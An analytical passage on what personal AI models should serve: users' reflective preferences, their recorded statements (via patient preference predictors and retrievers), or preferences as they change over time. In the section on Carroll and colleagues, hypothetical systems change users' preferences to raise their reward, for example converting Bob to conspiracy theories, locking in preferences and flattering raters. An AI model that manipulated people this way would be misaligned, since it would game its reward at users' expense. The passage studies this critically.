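A reasonable reply is that reflection needs to settle only some questions. A model could simulate 20 conversations with Maya that cover the same facts in different orders. If she ended up preferring to cook in 19 of them, the model could suggest cooking with some confidence. If she did in only 11, it should leave the choice to her. This test is only as reliable as the simulation, since a model that had learned from cookery blogs might get 19 out of 20 even if the real Maya would not prefer to cook.

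### Whether there is a rational self to recover

In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden challenge a deeper assumption. Some behavioral economists find that people choose inconsistently, treat the inconsistency as error, and try to work out what each person would have chosen without the error. This approach assumes that each person has an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychology that causes mistakes.

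Customers in a cafeteria might tend to take whichever food they see first, cake or fruit. The economists' method is meant to find which one the customer truly prefers. Infante and colleagues ask what would happen if the customer had unlimited attention and made no errors of reasoning. The customer might still find cake more appealing when it came first, without any error of logic. So correcting for mistakes need not reveal a stable preference. A developer who corrected Maya's choices for tiredness, hunger and the layout of the app might likewise find no definite preference.

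Maya's case is somewhat different because she calls the 50 dinners mistakes herself, so no economist had to infer that they were from an inconsistency. A supporter of reflection can also drop the idea of a hidden self and say that Maya forms a preference by thinking and did not have it all along. This reply seems right. But if reflection creates part of the preference, then a model that prompts and informs the reflection helps create it too, rather than just discovering what she wanted.

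### Choices that change the chooser

Dinner is an easy example because Maya will be much the same person tomorrow. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) concerns choices that people cannot assess in advance and that change what they value, such as having a first child. Maya cannot know before the birth what being a parent will be like for her, and afterwards she may care about different things and be glad of a choice that would have appalled her before. Ashton and Franklin mention chronic illness as another experience that can change people's meta-preferences, which are otherwise fairly stable.

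This makes later endorsement a dangerous target. A model could correctly predict that Maya will be glad if she has a child and also glad if she doesn't, so it couldn't use her later approval to decide which to recommend. Any change that makes a person approve of it, including joining a cult, would pass the test of later endorsement.

Paul suggests that people can choose such an experience to discover who they will become. A fitted model could help by giving Maya other parents' accounts, although Paul doubts that testimony can replace knowing what the experience would be like for oneself. The model should not base advice on its forecast of her future approval. Transformative choices are rare, so this objection limits the reflective standard more than it refutes it, although these are the choices on which people most want advice.

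### Paternalism and the developers' answer to it

Isaiah Berlin warned in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that people who claim to know someone's "real" self can use that claim to overrule what the person actually says. A dinner app could overrule its user in the same way. Suppose Maya would regret 50 of 70 takeaways and enjoy the other 20, and the app predicts correctly four times in five for each group. It will flag 40 that she would regret and 4 that she would enjoy. If it responds with a reminder, she can dismiss each of the four mistaken ones with a tap. If it hides the takeaway option, she misses four dinners she would have enjoyed, and the app may never receive evidence of its mistakes.

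The large AI developers have written both the reflective standard and the worry about paternalism into their rules. Anthropic trains its Claude models using a long description of the values and behavior it wants from them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists what Claude should attend to when it helps someone. Immediate desires are what the person is asking for, interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally. Final goals are the purposes behind the request, so when someone asks Claude to fix one bug, it should point out others. The list also includes unstated standards, the user's right to decide matters within their own life, and their wellbeing, including long-term flourishing.

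In the document, acceptable reliance on Claude is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, so they can rely on Claude for that unless they have said that they want to improve their own skills. By this test, Claude could plan Maya's dinners indefinitely if she only wanted to eat, but should teach her some recipes if she had said that she wanted to become a cook. The test is narrower than Railton's account because it covers only reliance. For other requests, Askell and colleagues ask for a balance and warn against assuming too much about what the user "really" wants. They do not say how much regret would outweigh a direct order for noodles.

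The January text appears to be current, since the web page for Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* still opened with essentially the same preface in late November 2026. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, has changed more recently. In its October 2026 announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI argues that models must go beyond interpreting specific instructions and understand people's intentions and values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on using conversations and memories as evidence of what people intend. But the model should not overgeneralize from a user's history or let it override the details of a request, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. If Maya asks for a recipe, for example, the model should give her one rather than a list of restaurants,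 despite her 70 takeaways.

Mowshowitz also quotes the passage closest to the philosophers' view, in which OpenAI says it wants its model, GPT, to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more deliberately. For instance, GPT can tell a user who is about to send an angry email that they might regret it. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made".

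This is a good answer to Berlin, because it makes reflection something the user does with the model's help. The model uses its prediction only to decide when to speak up. The angry email is a fairly easy case, though, since waiting does little harm and the user can't take the email back. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers that several considerations already support, so they teach little about difficult cases. Maya's case is harder, because she is hungry now and the helpful reminder would arrive every evening. The approach also requires the user to be present. The copy Branwen hopes for would send out most of its work without the user reading it, so it would have to act on its predictions.

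### Who profits from the answer

A company that estimates what its users would endorse has an interest in the result. Suzanne Nossel, a member of the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's content decisions, argues in a personal capacity in *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* that a likable model is also good for engagement, attachment and revenue, and that Anthropic writes as if its commercial and ethical aims were the same. Anthropic's constitution for Claude gives users no right of appeal and provides for no outside review. Nossel thinks it promises that Claude will mean well but doesn't promise that users will be protected.

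Askell and colleagues address part of this. They acknowledge that Claude is central to Anthropic's commercial success, but reject technology that serves people's short-term interest to their long-term detriment. They want people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it does them good and not out of compulsion. Nossel would reply that Facebook also spoke of its social mission. The criticism is especially strong for the reflective standard, because a user cannot easily disprove a claim about what they would approve of after more thought. If a company reached the convenient conclusion that Maya would endorse relying on its model for every meal, she would have no record to contradict it.

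Publishing the rules helps somewhat. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* argues that people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does, so that they can question it. OpenAI has also asked the public where they disagree with the new version of its rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). But neither step lets Maya contest a model's conclusions about her.

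Maya's position is even weaker if the model reaches her through another business. A delivery company that built its app on Claude would be what Askell and colleagues call an operator, and operators get somewhat more trust than users by default. They can restrict Claude to their core business without giving reasons. In one of the constitution's examples, an airline can forbid it to discuss the weather. An instruction never to suggest cooking would probably be acceptable for the same reason. Operators can't override some protections for users, but those are unlikely to cover a suggestion that Maya boil some pasta, so the model could follow the instruction even with an excellent estimate of what she would want on reflection.

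## The case for relying on the person's own statements: predicting patients' choices

Maya cannot easily dispute a company's estimate of what she would want after more thought, but she can check a quotation. If her dinner app shows her a message she wrote in March, "I want to cook on weeknights unless I've worked late," she can look up who she wrote it to and say whether it still applies. On this view, a system should find and show what its user has said rather than infer what the user would say.

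The fullest arguments for relying on the person's own statements come from medicine. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites studies showing that between a quarter and a third of hospitalized adults lack the capacity to make key treatment decisions when they come up.

### Deciding as the patient would have decided

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with the case of S, a married 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped at home. Six months later she was in a persistent vegetative state and depended on tube feeding. She had left no advance directive, a document stating what treatment a person would want if they could no longer decide. Her husband and her parents disagreed strongly about what she would have wanted.

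In much of the world, relatives in this position have to use substituted judgment, which means choosing as the patient would if she could, even when they prefer another option or think it better. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this into a factual question, what the patient would decide in her present circumstances if she had the capacity, and a moral claim, that her relatives ought to decide the same way.

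Funer and Hempeler describe a widely accepted ranking in which substituted judgment is a fallback for when the patient expressed no wishes in advance. Surrogates (the people deciding for the patient) then work out her presumed wishes from her values, past choices and remarks. If they know nothing about her values, they choose what would benefit her most.

In studies with hypothetical scenarios, surrogates misjudge about a third of their relatives' preferences. Many also find deciding for a relative distressing and feel guilty afterwards.

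Annette Rid and David Wendler therefore proposed a patient preference predictor in 2014. Researchers would ask a large sample of the public what treatment they would want in various situations and record their age, gender, religion and so on. A statistical model would then estimate what a patient with given characteristics would probably want. If most women like S in the survey would refuse tube feeding, the model would predict that S would too. Rid and Wendler thought the prediction could inform the discussion, serve as a weak default that a surrogate could reject, or be a strong default that doctors would follow unless they had compelling reasons to think it contradicted the patient's values.

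Critics objected that the prediction does not depend on S's own reasons. A woman with the same characteristics but the opposite convictions would get the same prediction.

### A language model of one patient

Earp and colleagues designed the Personalized Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, to answer that objection. It would be a language model fine-tuned on text that the patient wrote or that describes her. The sources could include emails, blog posts, health records and purchases, as well as questionnaires or games in which she traded off outcomes while she was well. Developers could give medically relevant text more influence by training on it more times. Doctors and relatives could then ask the model what the patient would want, how sure she would be, and how much say she would want her family to have.

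The P4 is close to the copy that Branwen wants, but it has a different target. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), the P4's proponents say it should identify treatment consistent with the patient's deeper values, rather than predict the choice she would actually make. If she had always refused injections because of a morbid fear of needles, the model should not rule out an intravenous drug for that reason. So the P4 uses the methods of imitation to serve something like the reflective standard.

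Georg Starke and Ralf Jox warn in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* (2024) that a fine-tuned model may fall back on the views most common in its original training data while using the patient's favorite phrases. It would then sound like S without reflecting her wishes. Earp and colleagues, who want to build and test such a model, regard this as a technical problem because developers can choose how strongly fine-tuning changes a model. The worry is still serious, because in the movie-tagging experiments described earlier, most of a personalized model's information about its user consisted of patterns learned from other people.

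### The Swiss prototype

Starke and Jox also complained that nobody had tested a preference predictor, and they then helped to build one. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025) describes three models trained to predict whether a person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. The survey data came from 1,811 people in Switzerland who took part in a long-running European study of health and aging. One model used only demographic data, another used information that a hospital would probably have on file, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences.

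They tested the models by five-fold cross-validation. They divided the participants into five groups and, for each group, tested a model trained on the other four. Accuracy reached 70.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. All three models predicted people's answers better than their partners did, and the best result matched or exceeded typical estimates of surrogates' accuracy.

Even the demographic model beat the partners, so this result shows how badly partners predict at least as much as it shows the value of personal data. The meaning of the scores also depends on how the answers were distributed. If 65% of the participants had wanted CPR, always predicting "yes" would have scored 65% without using any information about them.

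Earp and colleagues call the prototype "P4-like", but its models learned from many people's answers to the same survey and applied the resulting patterns to each new person. A P4 would instead learn from one person's own writing, such as emails, and would have to answer questions that nobody had thought to put in a survey. The prototype is good evidence that Rid and Wendler's idea can work for one yes-or-no question, but weak evidence for the P4, because it didn't test a language model that had learned from a person's own writing.

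### Unnecessary or unhelpful

Beatrice Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that the P4 would be of little use even if it worked as intended. Its proponents want the prediction to be accurate and to rest on the patient's own expressed views, since otherwise it is no improvement on the population-based predictor. The argument starts from these two aims.

1. Fine-tuning teaches a model which words the patient was likely to write. This reveals her treatment preferences only if her writing contains views that bear on the treatment.
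2. If it does, her doctors and relatives could read those views themselves. The P4 is then unnecessary. It is also worse than reading, because training removes the date, the listener and whether she was joking.
3. If it does not, the P4 still gives an answer, which it draws from patterns in the general population. The answer may be right, but not because of anything she said. The P4 is then unhelpful, and also misleading, because it appears to be personal.

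In one of Marchegiani's illustrations of the last step, a model has learned that people who order Chinese food and watch horror films tend to refuse life support. It might correctly predict that a patient with those habits would refuse it too. But relatives who knew how the model had reached this prediction would hardly want to rely on it, and there is currently no reliable way to find out how a fine-tuned model reaches its predictions.

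Marchegiani proposes a Patient Preference Retriever instead. It would use vector search, which converts the question and each passage in the patient's records into lists of numbers representing their meaning, and finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Unlike the retrieval methods described earlier, which put the results into a model's prompt, it would show the passages word for word to the family and doctors, who would decide what they mean. Each passage would come with its date, its context and a link to the original.

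The main example is Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be completely paralyzed if she survived on life support. The table compares the two systems for three versions of her records.

| Alice's records | P4 | Retriever |
|---|---|---|
| A month ago she told a close friend that she could imagine nothing worse than such a life | She would refuse life support | The message, with its date and context |
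| Nothing about illness, death or religion | A confident guess | Nothing, or loosely related remarks |
| Years of agreeing with her church that withdrawing life support is a sin, then recent private doubts | She would accept life support | Both sets of statements |

In the last version, the P4 goes wrong for the same reason that Maya's app keeps suggesting takeaway. Suppose Alice wrote 200 messages supporting her church's teaching and six expressing doubt. A model fitted to their frequency would give her old view a probability of 97%. To make the two views equally probable, developers would have to give the six messages about 33 times as much weight as the others, and they would need to know in advance which six to choose. Giving more weight to recent messages might not help, because Alice kept repeating the old view to her family for fear of what they would think.

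Retrieval can also invade privacy. A search through someone's private messages may reveal an affair or their sexual orientation to the relatives they hid it from, and it exposes the friends they wrote to. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could read the results first.

The retriever also interprets more than its description suggests. In Marchegiani's sample output, it sorts Alice's statements into those for and against life support. It lists her registration as an organ donor as a sign that she might not want treatment, and "My faith is a big part of who I am" as a sign that she might. Both classifications are debatable, since many organ donors, for example, would want every chance of recovery first. A retriever that listed the passages without sorting them would be more faithful to the principle behind it.

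### When the record contains reasons but no decision

Marchegiani's dilemma depends on every record either indicating what the patient would want or not. Many records will be somewhere in between. Suppose Alice never mentioned life support, but turned down a knee operation because of the months of rehabilitation. She once wrote that she would rather have one more summer of walking than three years in bed, and she told her sister that she dreaded having strangers wash her. Alice gave reasons that bear on her present situation without making a decision about it.

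Marchegiani counts remarks about risk or religious values as relevant evidence, so the retriever should show these statements too. But somebody still has to infer from them what Alice would want, and relatives get such inferences wrong about a third of the time. The P4 would be unnecessary only if it were no better than relatives at combining the reasons.

Two experiments suggest that a person's earlier choices can predict new ones. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues made 50 synthetic patients from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each synthetic patient repeatedly chose between two treatments that differed in expected survival, health limitations and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, the language model GPT-4 predicted 20 new ones with 70.5% accuracy. With only five examples, its accuracy was 53%,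 barely better than chance.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) studied decisions about who should receive a donated organ, and its results were less favorable to language models. Showing the models 20 of a person's decisions did little or nothing to improve their predictions of that person's other decisions. But a small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions reached 82% accuracy when people had to choose, and 76% when they could also express indecision, so the examples did contain information that the language models had failed to use.

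These results show that the dilemma is overstated, because a record can support a prediction about a choice the person never discussed. But in both experiments the new questions had the same form as the old ones, and inferring a choice about life support from one about a knee operation is a much larger extrapolation. Synthetic patients may also be more consistent than real ones.

The part of Marchegiani's argument that survives is that any prediction should come with the statements it rests on. Earp and colleagues come close to accepting this. In their example of a useful explanation, a P4 cites an email from June 1990 in which a man called John wrote that he would never want to be kept alive if he couldn't communicate. A retriever would find that email, while a fine-tuned model without retrieval might get the date wrong or invent the email. A better design would retrieve the passages first,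 show them to the family, and only then offer an inference, labeled as one. Even so, Starke and Jox doubt that surrogates would feel free to disregard a predictor known to be more accurate than they are.

### Predicting a decision and making one

Some defenders of relying on the patient's own statements would object even to a perfectly accurate predictor. Funer and Hempeler quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who say that an advance directive is more than evidence of what someone would choose, because the person makes a choice by signing it. Similarly, a bank that correctly predicts that a customer would give £100 to a charity is not allowed to send the money, because the customer has not authorized it.

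The bioethicist Marco Annoni similarly argues in *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?* (BMJ, 2024) that respecting autonomy can't be reduced to delivering the "right" treatment. Annoni would justify predictors on other grounds, such as honoring the patient's identity and easing the burden on relatives. The objection also applies to much of what a retriever finds, since a remark in a group chat is not an instruction to a doctor. Marchegiani replies that some private messages do record decisions, such as when someone talks through organ donation with a friend and decides to become a donor.

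This argument explains why a signed directive should outrank a prediction. It has less force where there is no directive, because somebody must then decide for the patient, and an accurate guess seems better than an inaccurate one. Directives are also scarce and often too vague to apply. Earp and colleagues cite a review that found no evidence that advance care planning makes care more likely to match patients' goals. Funer and Hempeler accept that directives have a mixed record, but would rather use AI to help people write better ones than to predict what they would have written.

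A choice can also be deliberate but badly informed. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023), in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, found that older Swiss adults who overestimated how many people survive CPR were more likely to want it. The finding is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that correct figures would change their minds. But many directive forms include a question about CPR, and a person who ticks "yes" because television dramas led them to overestimate survival has made a choice that Brandt would want to revisit. A predictor trained on such answers would learn to reproduce choices based on that mistake.

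### Authenticity and validation

Several critics of the P4 object to training it on social media, where people present the version of their lives they want others to see. Earp and colleagues agree that posts are often unrepresentative, and suggest using interviews, questionnaires and health records as well or instead. They add that some people express themselves more honestly online than in person, and that these people tend to post more often and more revealingly, so a system might learn to recognize them. They present this as a possibility to explore, and the evidence supports about that much.

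They are more persuasive when they point out that formal planning has the same problem. Someone filling in a directive with their children in the room may emphasize their religious or family values and not mention that they want independence. This counts against treating a statement as authentic just because the person made it. It is also a reason to show the context of each statement, since Alice's relatives could discount what she told her family only if they knew who she was talking to.

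Validation is harder, because nobody can ask S whether the model was right. If doctors withdraw treatment, she dies, and if she recovers, her illness may have changed what she wants. Starke and Jox consider this a crucial difference from diagnostic AI, where doctors can usually find out later whether it was correct. Earp and colleagues reply that the problem affects human surrogates just as much, so the fair test is to compare the two. Researchers can ask healthy people about hypothetical scenarios and see whether a P4 or a relative predicts their answers better. They can also use older data to predict the choices of people who are close to losing capacity, then check the predictions against what these people say shortly before they lose it and, if they recover, afterwards.

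This reply fairly defends prediction in general, but it fits the P4's stated aim badly. A model scores well on the test by matching what people say they would choose, while the P4 is supposed to look past choices that come from panic or phobia. If a man with a needle phobia tells the researchers that he would refuse an injection, a P4 that recommends it fails the test even though it did what it is supposed to do. A retriever is easier to check because anyone can confirm that Alice wrote a particular sentence, although they can't confirm that the search found every sentence that mattered.

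Patients' wishes can change over time, and no method can prevent the errors this causes. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' wishes about end-of-life care stayed stable, but about 30% of patients changed theirs unpredictably. An old directive can therefore be wrong, and so can a model trained on old messages.

### Users who can still answer

Most users of a personal model are in a much better position than Alice. They can be wrong about themselves, but they can correct the system, and updating a stale statement takes only one question. The medical ranking still makes sense for them. The system should put what a user has deliberately asked for first and what it infers second, and use a general idea of what is good for people only as a last resort.

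The simplest application is a standing instruction, such as Maya's rule about cooking on weeknights. But having a statement on file does not ensure that a model will follow it. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four language models two medical cases, with and without a statement of the patient's values, such as caring more about quality of life than its length. The models acknowledged the statement every time, but their ratings of how aggressive the recommended treatment was, on a scale from 1 to 5, moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points, depending on the model. Requiring one of the models to list the patient's values first did not help.

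This was a small pilot with models that have since been replaced. The models rated their own recommendations, and in some cases a small change may have been medically correct. The results still suggest that Maya should judge her app by what it recommends rather than by its assurances.

Memory profiles could use the retriever's format. Maya can't tell from a line like "prefers takeaway on weeknights" whether she once said so or a model inferred it from her orders. The profile could keep her exact words with their date, and list inferences separately until she confirms or deletes them. Privacy is also less of a problem when the person reading the messages wrote them.

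A prediction can become the patient's own statement if the patient approves it in advance. Earp and colleagues credit Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style with suggesting that a P4 could fill in a draft directive while the person is still well enough to edit it. This answers part of Buchanan and Brock's objection, because the patient would sign the directive. The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a similar tool, a "patient co-pilot" that learns people's priorities from scenarios, shows which values lie behind each suggestion and points out inconsistencies. Participants agreed with an early prototype 86.7% of the time.

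Agreement of this kind is most informative when people give their own answers before they see the system's. Otherwise some of them will approve whatever they are shown, and the system's guess will be treated as their decision. Maya's app could draft ten rules about dinner from her messages and put the relevant quotation beside each one. For two or three of the rules, it could ask for her answer before showing its draft. If her answers often differed from the drafts, she would have good reason to read the others more carefully before approving them.

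## The case for governing how preferences change

Rules that a user has read and approved work well until she changes her mind. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman with health problems who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better. She tells it to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. The assistant now has two clear instructions from the same person and can't obey both.

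Carroll and colleagues then suppose that the developers trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, and that it learned during training that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. It would reassure her and support her fast-food habit, and she would end up truly satisfied. But she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made her first request. Her latest statement is sincere, but the assistant helped to produce it.

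People who hold the fourth position would judge a system by how it affects what a person wants over time, because they conclude that no snapshot of the person is the right target. Snapshots do become outdated. *HorizonBench* (2026) reports surveys of 160 people over 13 weeks, in which about 17.5% of life events changed people's preferences. AI systems may cause some of the change, since *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that a month of personal conversations with an AI made people more inclined to take personal matters to one.

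### A model in which wants can change

Engineers usually describe a task for an AI system as a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available, the probability that each action leads to each new state, and a reward function that scores every step. The engineers look for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. The reward function stays the same throughout. Carroll and colleagues let it change, and call the result a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process:

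$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

Here $S$ contains the states of the world and $A$ the actions. The new element is $\Theta$, the set of mental states the person could be in. Each mental state $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The transition function $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of the next world state and mental state, given the current ones and the system's action. An action can therefore change what the person wants as well as what they get.

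A mental state includes anything that affects how the person rates things, such as beliefs and moods. Maya would be in one mental state when hungry at seven in the evening and another when rested at breakfast. Carroll and colleagues doubt that hunger should count as a change in preferences. But current methods for learning a reward function cannot reliably distinguish hunger's effect on ratings from a change in preferences, so the model uses whatever ratings those methods would find.

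The definition doesn't specify which version of the person should score a given step. Maya at breakfast can score last night's noodles, and so can Maya at seven. If one policy is best according to every version, the developer doesn't need to choose between versions. Otherwise, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous, and the developer has to decide which version's judgment counts.

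### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or leave him alone, which turns him back. The table gives his score for a single step.

| Who is scoring | Leave him alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at the start | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

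It seems fair to score each moment by what Bob wants at that moment, since he is the one living through it. This objective is called real-time reward:

$$r_1(\theta_1) + r_2(\theta_2) + \dots + r_H(\theta_H)$$

Here $r_k(\theta_k)$ is the score that Bob gives step $k$ in his mental state at that step, and $H$ is the number of steps the system plans for. If the system shows Bob conspiracy theories every time, he scores the first step at −100, because he still hates them, and every later step at 100. The total is 0 after two steps, compared with 20 for leaving him alone, but 100 after three steps, compared with 30. So a system that plans three or more steps ahead gets the highest total by converting Bob at once and keeping him converted.

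The result depends heavily on who does the scoring. Here are the totals for three steps.

| Who scores all three steps | Left alone throughout | Shown conspiracy theories throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob as he is at each moment | 30 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) use something close to the middle row. Their reward is usually a click or another sign of engagement, which the user gives in whatever frame of mind they are in at the time.

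Adding up real-time rewards assumes that Bob uses the same scale before and after he becomes a conspiracy theorist, so a higher total doesn't by itself show that he is better off. Another of the paper's examples shows how much this assumption matters. A person in their ordinary state gives inaction a score of 5 and influence a score of 0. Influence puts them in a more generous state, where they give inaction 25 and influence 20. Both versions prefer inaction by five points. Yet over three steps, influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, while inaction at every step earns 15. An app that used this objective could raise its total by keeping Maya in a mood where she rates everything highly, even if in every mood she disliked the way it did this.

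A theorem in the paper extends the problem beyond Bob's numbers to cases where a person has two possible reward functions, the system can permanently switch the person from one to the other, and every action has a predictable result. If the long-run average score after the switch is higher than the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always make the switch.

Making the system plan less far ahead would protect Bob, but not everyone. Clickbait gets a click immediately but loses the user's trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it. YouTube experimented with longer planning partly for this reason. It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is planning. Suppose a recommender picks one video at a time, based on how long it predicts the user will keep watching that session. If its developers keep retraining it on the results, under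 ideal conditions it ends up with the same policy as a long-term planner.

The same scores also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. A digital personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She hates this until she has started, and then she approves of it. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but would at least consider nudging Diana. A rule that looks only at the scores and the transitions can't treat the two cases differently, because both are the same for Bob and Diana. The difference is presumably in how the change comes about, since exercise gives Diana energy and conspiracy theories give Bob false beliefs.

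### Derek and the poems

An obvious response is to judge everything by the person's initial preferences, so that a system gains nothing by changing them into someone easier to please. Developers do roughly this when they fit a personal reward model once and then train a system to score well on it. This approach gives the right result in Bob's case, at least if the developer fits the model before Bob has seen any conspiracy theories.

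Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man named Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him, but if he became a poet, he would come to dislike the life. Judged by his original preferences, the assistant should push him into poetry and then encourage him forever. The poet he becomes would score every step at −10, for a total of −500 over 50 steps. One can construct examples in which the later self's total is arbitrarily low.

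So a system can serve a person's original preferences by turning them into someone who no longer has those preferences. A system that maximizes real-time reward happens to treat Derek well, because his later misery counts and so it leaves him alone. But real-time reward fails Bob, and the objective that protects Bob fails Derek.

Pushing Derek is less clearly wrong than converting Bob. Derek accepted in advance that poetry might not make him happy, and many people value an achievement that made them miserable at the time. The more serious fault is that the system would keep encouraging him after he wanted to stop. An assistant that helped him start and then listened to him would be much easier to defend.

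### How a system locks in a preference

Reward lock-in occurs when Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer fits his reward model. The system then gets the most reward by showing him conspiracy theories forever. Suppose he changes his mind anyway after an argument with his sister and no longer wants to see them. The fitted reward model still assigns a score of 100 to showing them, so the system shows them again and turns him back into a conspiracy theorist.

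A system can also prevent a preference from changing. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot helping a person in a cooking game, where the person can deliver onions or plates and enjoys a task more after doing it. Someone who cares only about plates has an onion preference of 0. Delivering one onion raises it to 0.5, and delivering a second raises it to 0.75. A robot that serves the original preference would stop the person from delivering the first onion, since someone who likes onions will spend less time on plates. Similarly, if cooking made Maya fonder of cooking, an app fitted to her love of takeaway would serve that preference better by keeping her from cooking.

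*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) observes that a system that learns only from past preferences gives no weight to the person's future selves, and suggests that rapid updating could partly prevent lock-in. Such updating should help when people change on their own. If Maya learns to cook from her sister and tells the app, weekly updates will reflect the change within a week.

Retraining helps much less when the system has kept the person's preferences from changing. Bob is still a conspiracy theorist who has seen only conspiracy theories, and each time the developer asks what he wants, he asks for more. The retrained model therefore makes the same predictions as the old one. The problem is hard to notice because a developer who checked those predictions against Bob's answers would find them accurate.

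### Eight answers to the question of whose judgment counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including the two already described. They intend each as a reasonable idea of what alignment could mean for someone whose preferences change.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Why choose it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | They are the one living through it | The system gains by making them easier to please |
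| Final reward | The person at the end, looking back | People often judge better in hindsight | The system can produce someone who approves |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Ignoring later changes seems to remove any reason to cause them | Lock-in, or a later self who is miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The people they would have become without the system | It leaves room for growth | It gives up on better growth, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
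| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided that their preferences develop as they would have without the system | It rules out influence | Often little is left except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step at a time | A system that ignores the future can't plan to shape it | Clickbait pays immediately, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One chosen version, perhaps an ideal one | Someone is confident that this version is right | Somebody has to choose, and serving that version can still change the person into another |
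| ParetoUD | Every version the system could bring about | Nobody ends up worse off than without the system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

The other positions on what a personal model should aim for fit into this table. A frozen copy trained on Maya's past serves an earlier Maya. Ideal-advisor theories such as Railton's use a privileged version of her. Her morning reviews work like a small final reward because she gives them after the meal. An app could get better reviews by changing how she feels in the morning.

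Carroll and colleagues suggest that the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings also resembles final reward. Raters judge an answer after reading all of it, so flattery or an authoritative tone can improve the rating by influencing them as they read. They admit that this stretches the idea of a changing preference, since the change lasts about as long as it takes to read a paragraph.

### When every version of the person has a veto

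The last row of the table is the paper's own proposal. UD stands for unambiguous desirability, and a policy $\pi$ has it if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \text{ in } \Theta,$$

where $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected total as version $\theta$ would score it, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. The word "Pareto" refers to how the system chooses among the policies that pass. It must pick one that can't be improved for any version without making things worse for another. This avoids comparing scores between versions, since each version only compares the policy with inaction on its own scale.

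This approach works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would prefer whichever career they ended up in, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst, so the system can encourage either career.

Few situations are like Taylor's. Bob's initial self prefers 10 to −100 at every step, so he rightly vetoes even one conspiracy theory. But Diana, when tired, vetoes her nudge for the same reason. If Maya finds a reminder about cooking even slightly annoying at seven in the evening, her annoyance blocks it, however grateful she would be at breakfast. Doing nothing always passes, because the test compares every option with doing nothing.

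The condition also gives a veto to versions of the user who may never exist, because it covers every version the system could bring about, even by outrageous means. If an app could turn Maya into someone who hated all vegetables, that hypothetical Maya would have a say in whether the app may suggest a salad today.

Doing nothing is also hard to define in practice. A news feed, for instance, has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as inaction and concede that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. A different choice could change which policies pass.

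Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers must either accept very cautious systems or make contestable judgments about which influences are acceptable. If doing nothing is the only acceptable option, developers should ask whether to build the system at all. The analysis assumes that the system has complete information about every reward function and how each one changes, so better data would not remove the dilemma. The examples are tiny and involve no real users, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without any theory of changing selves.

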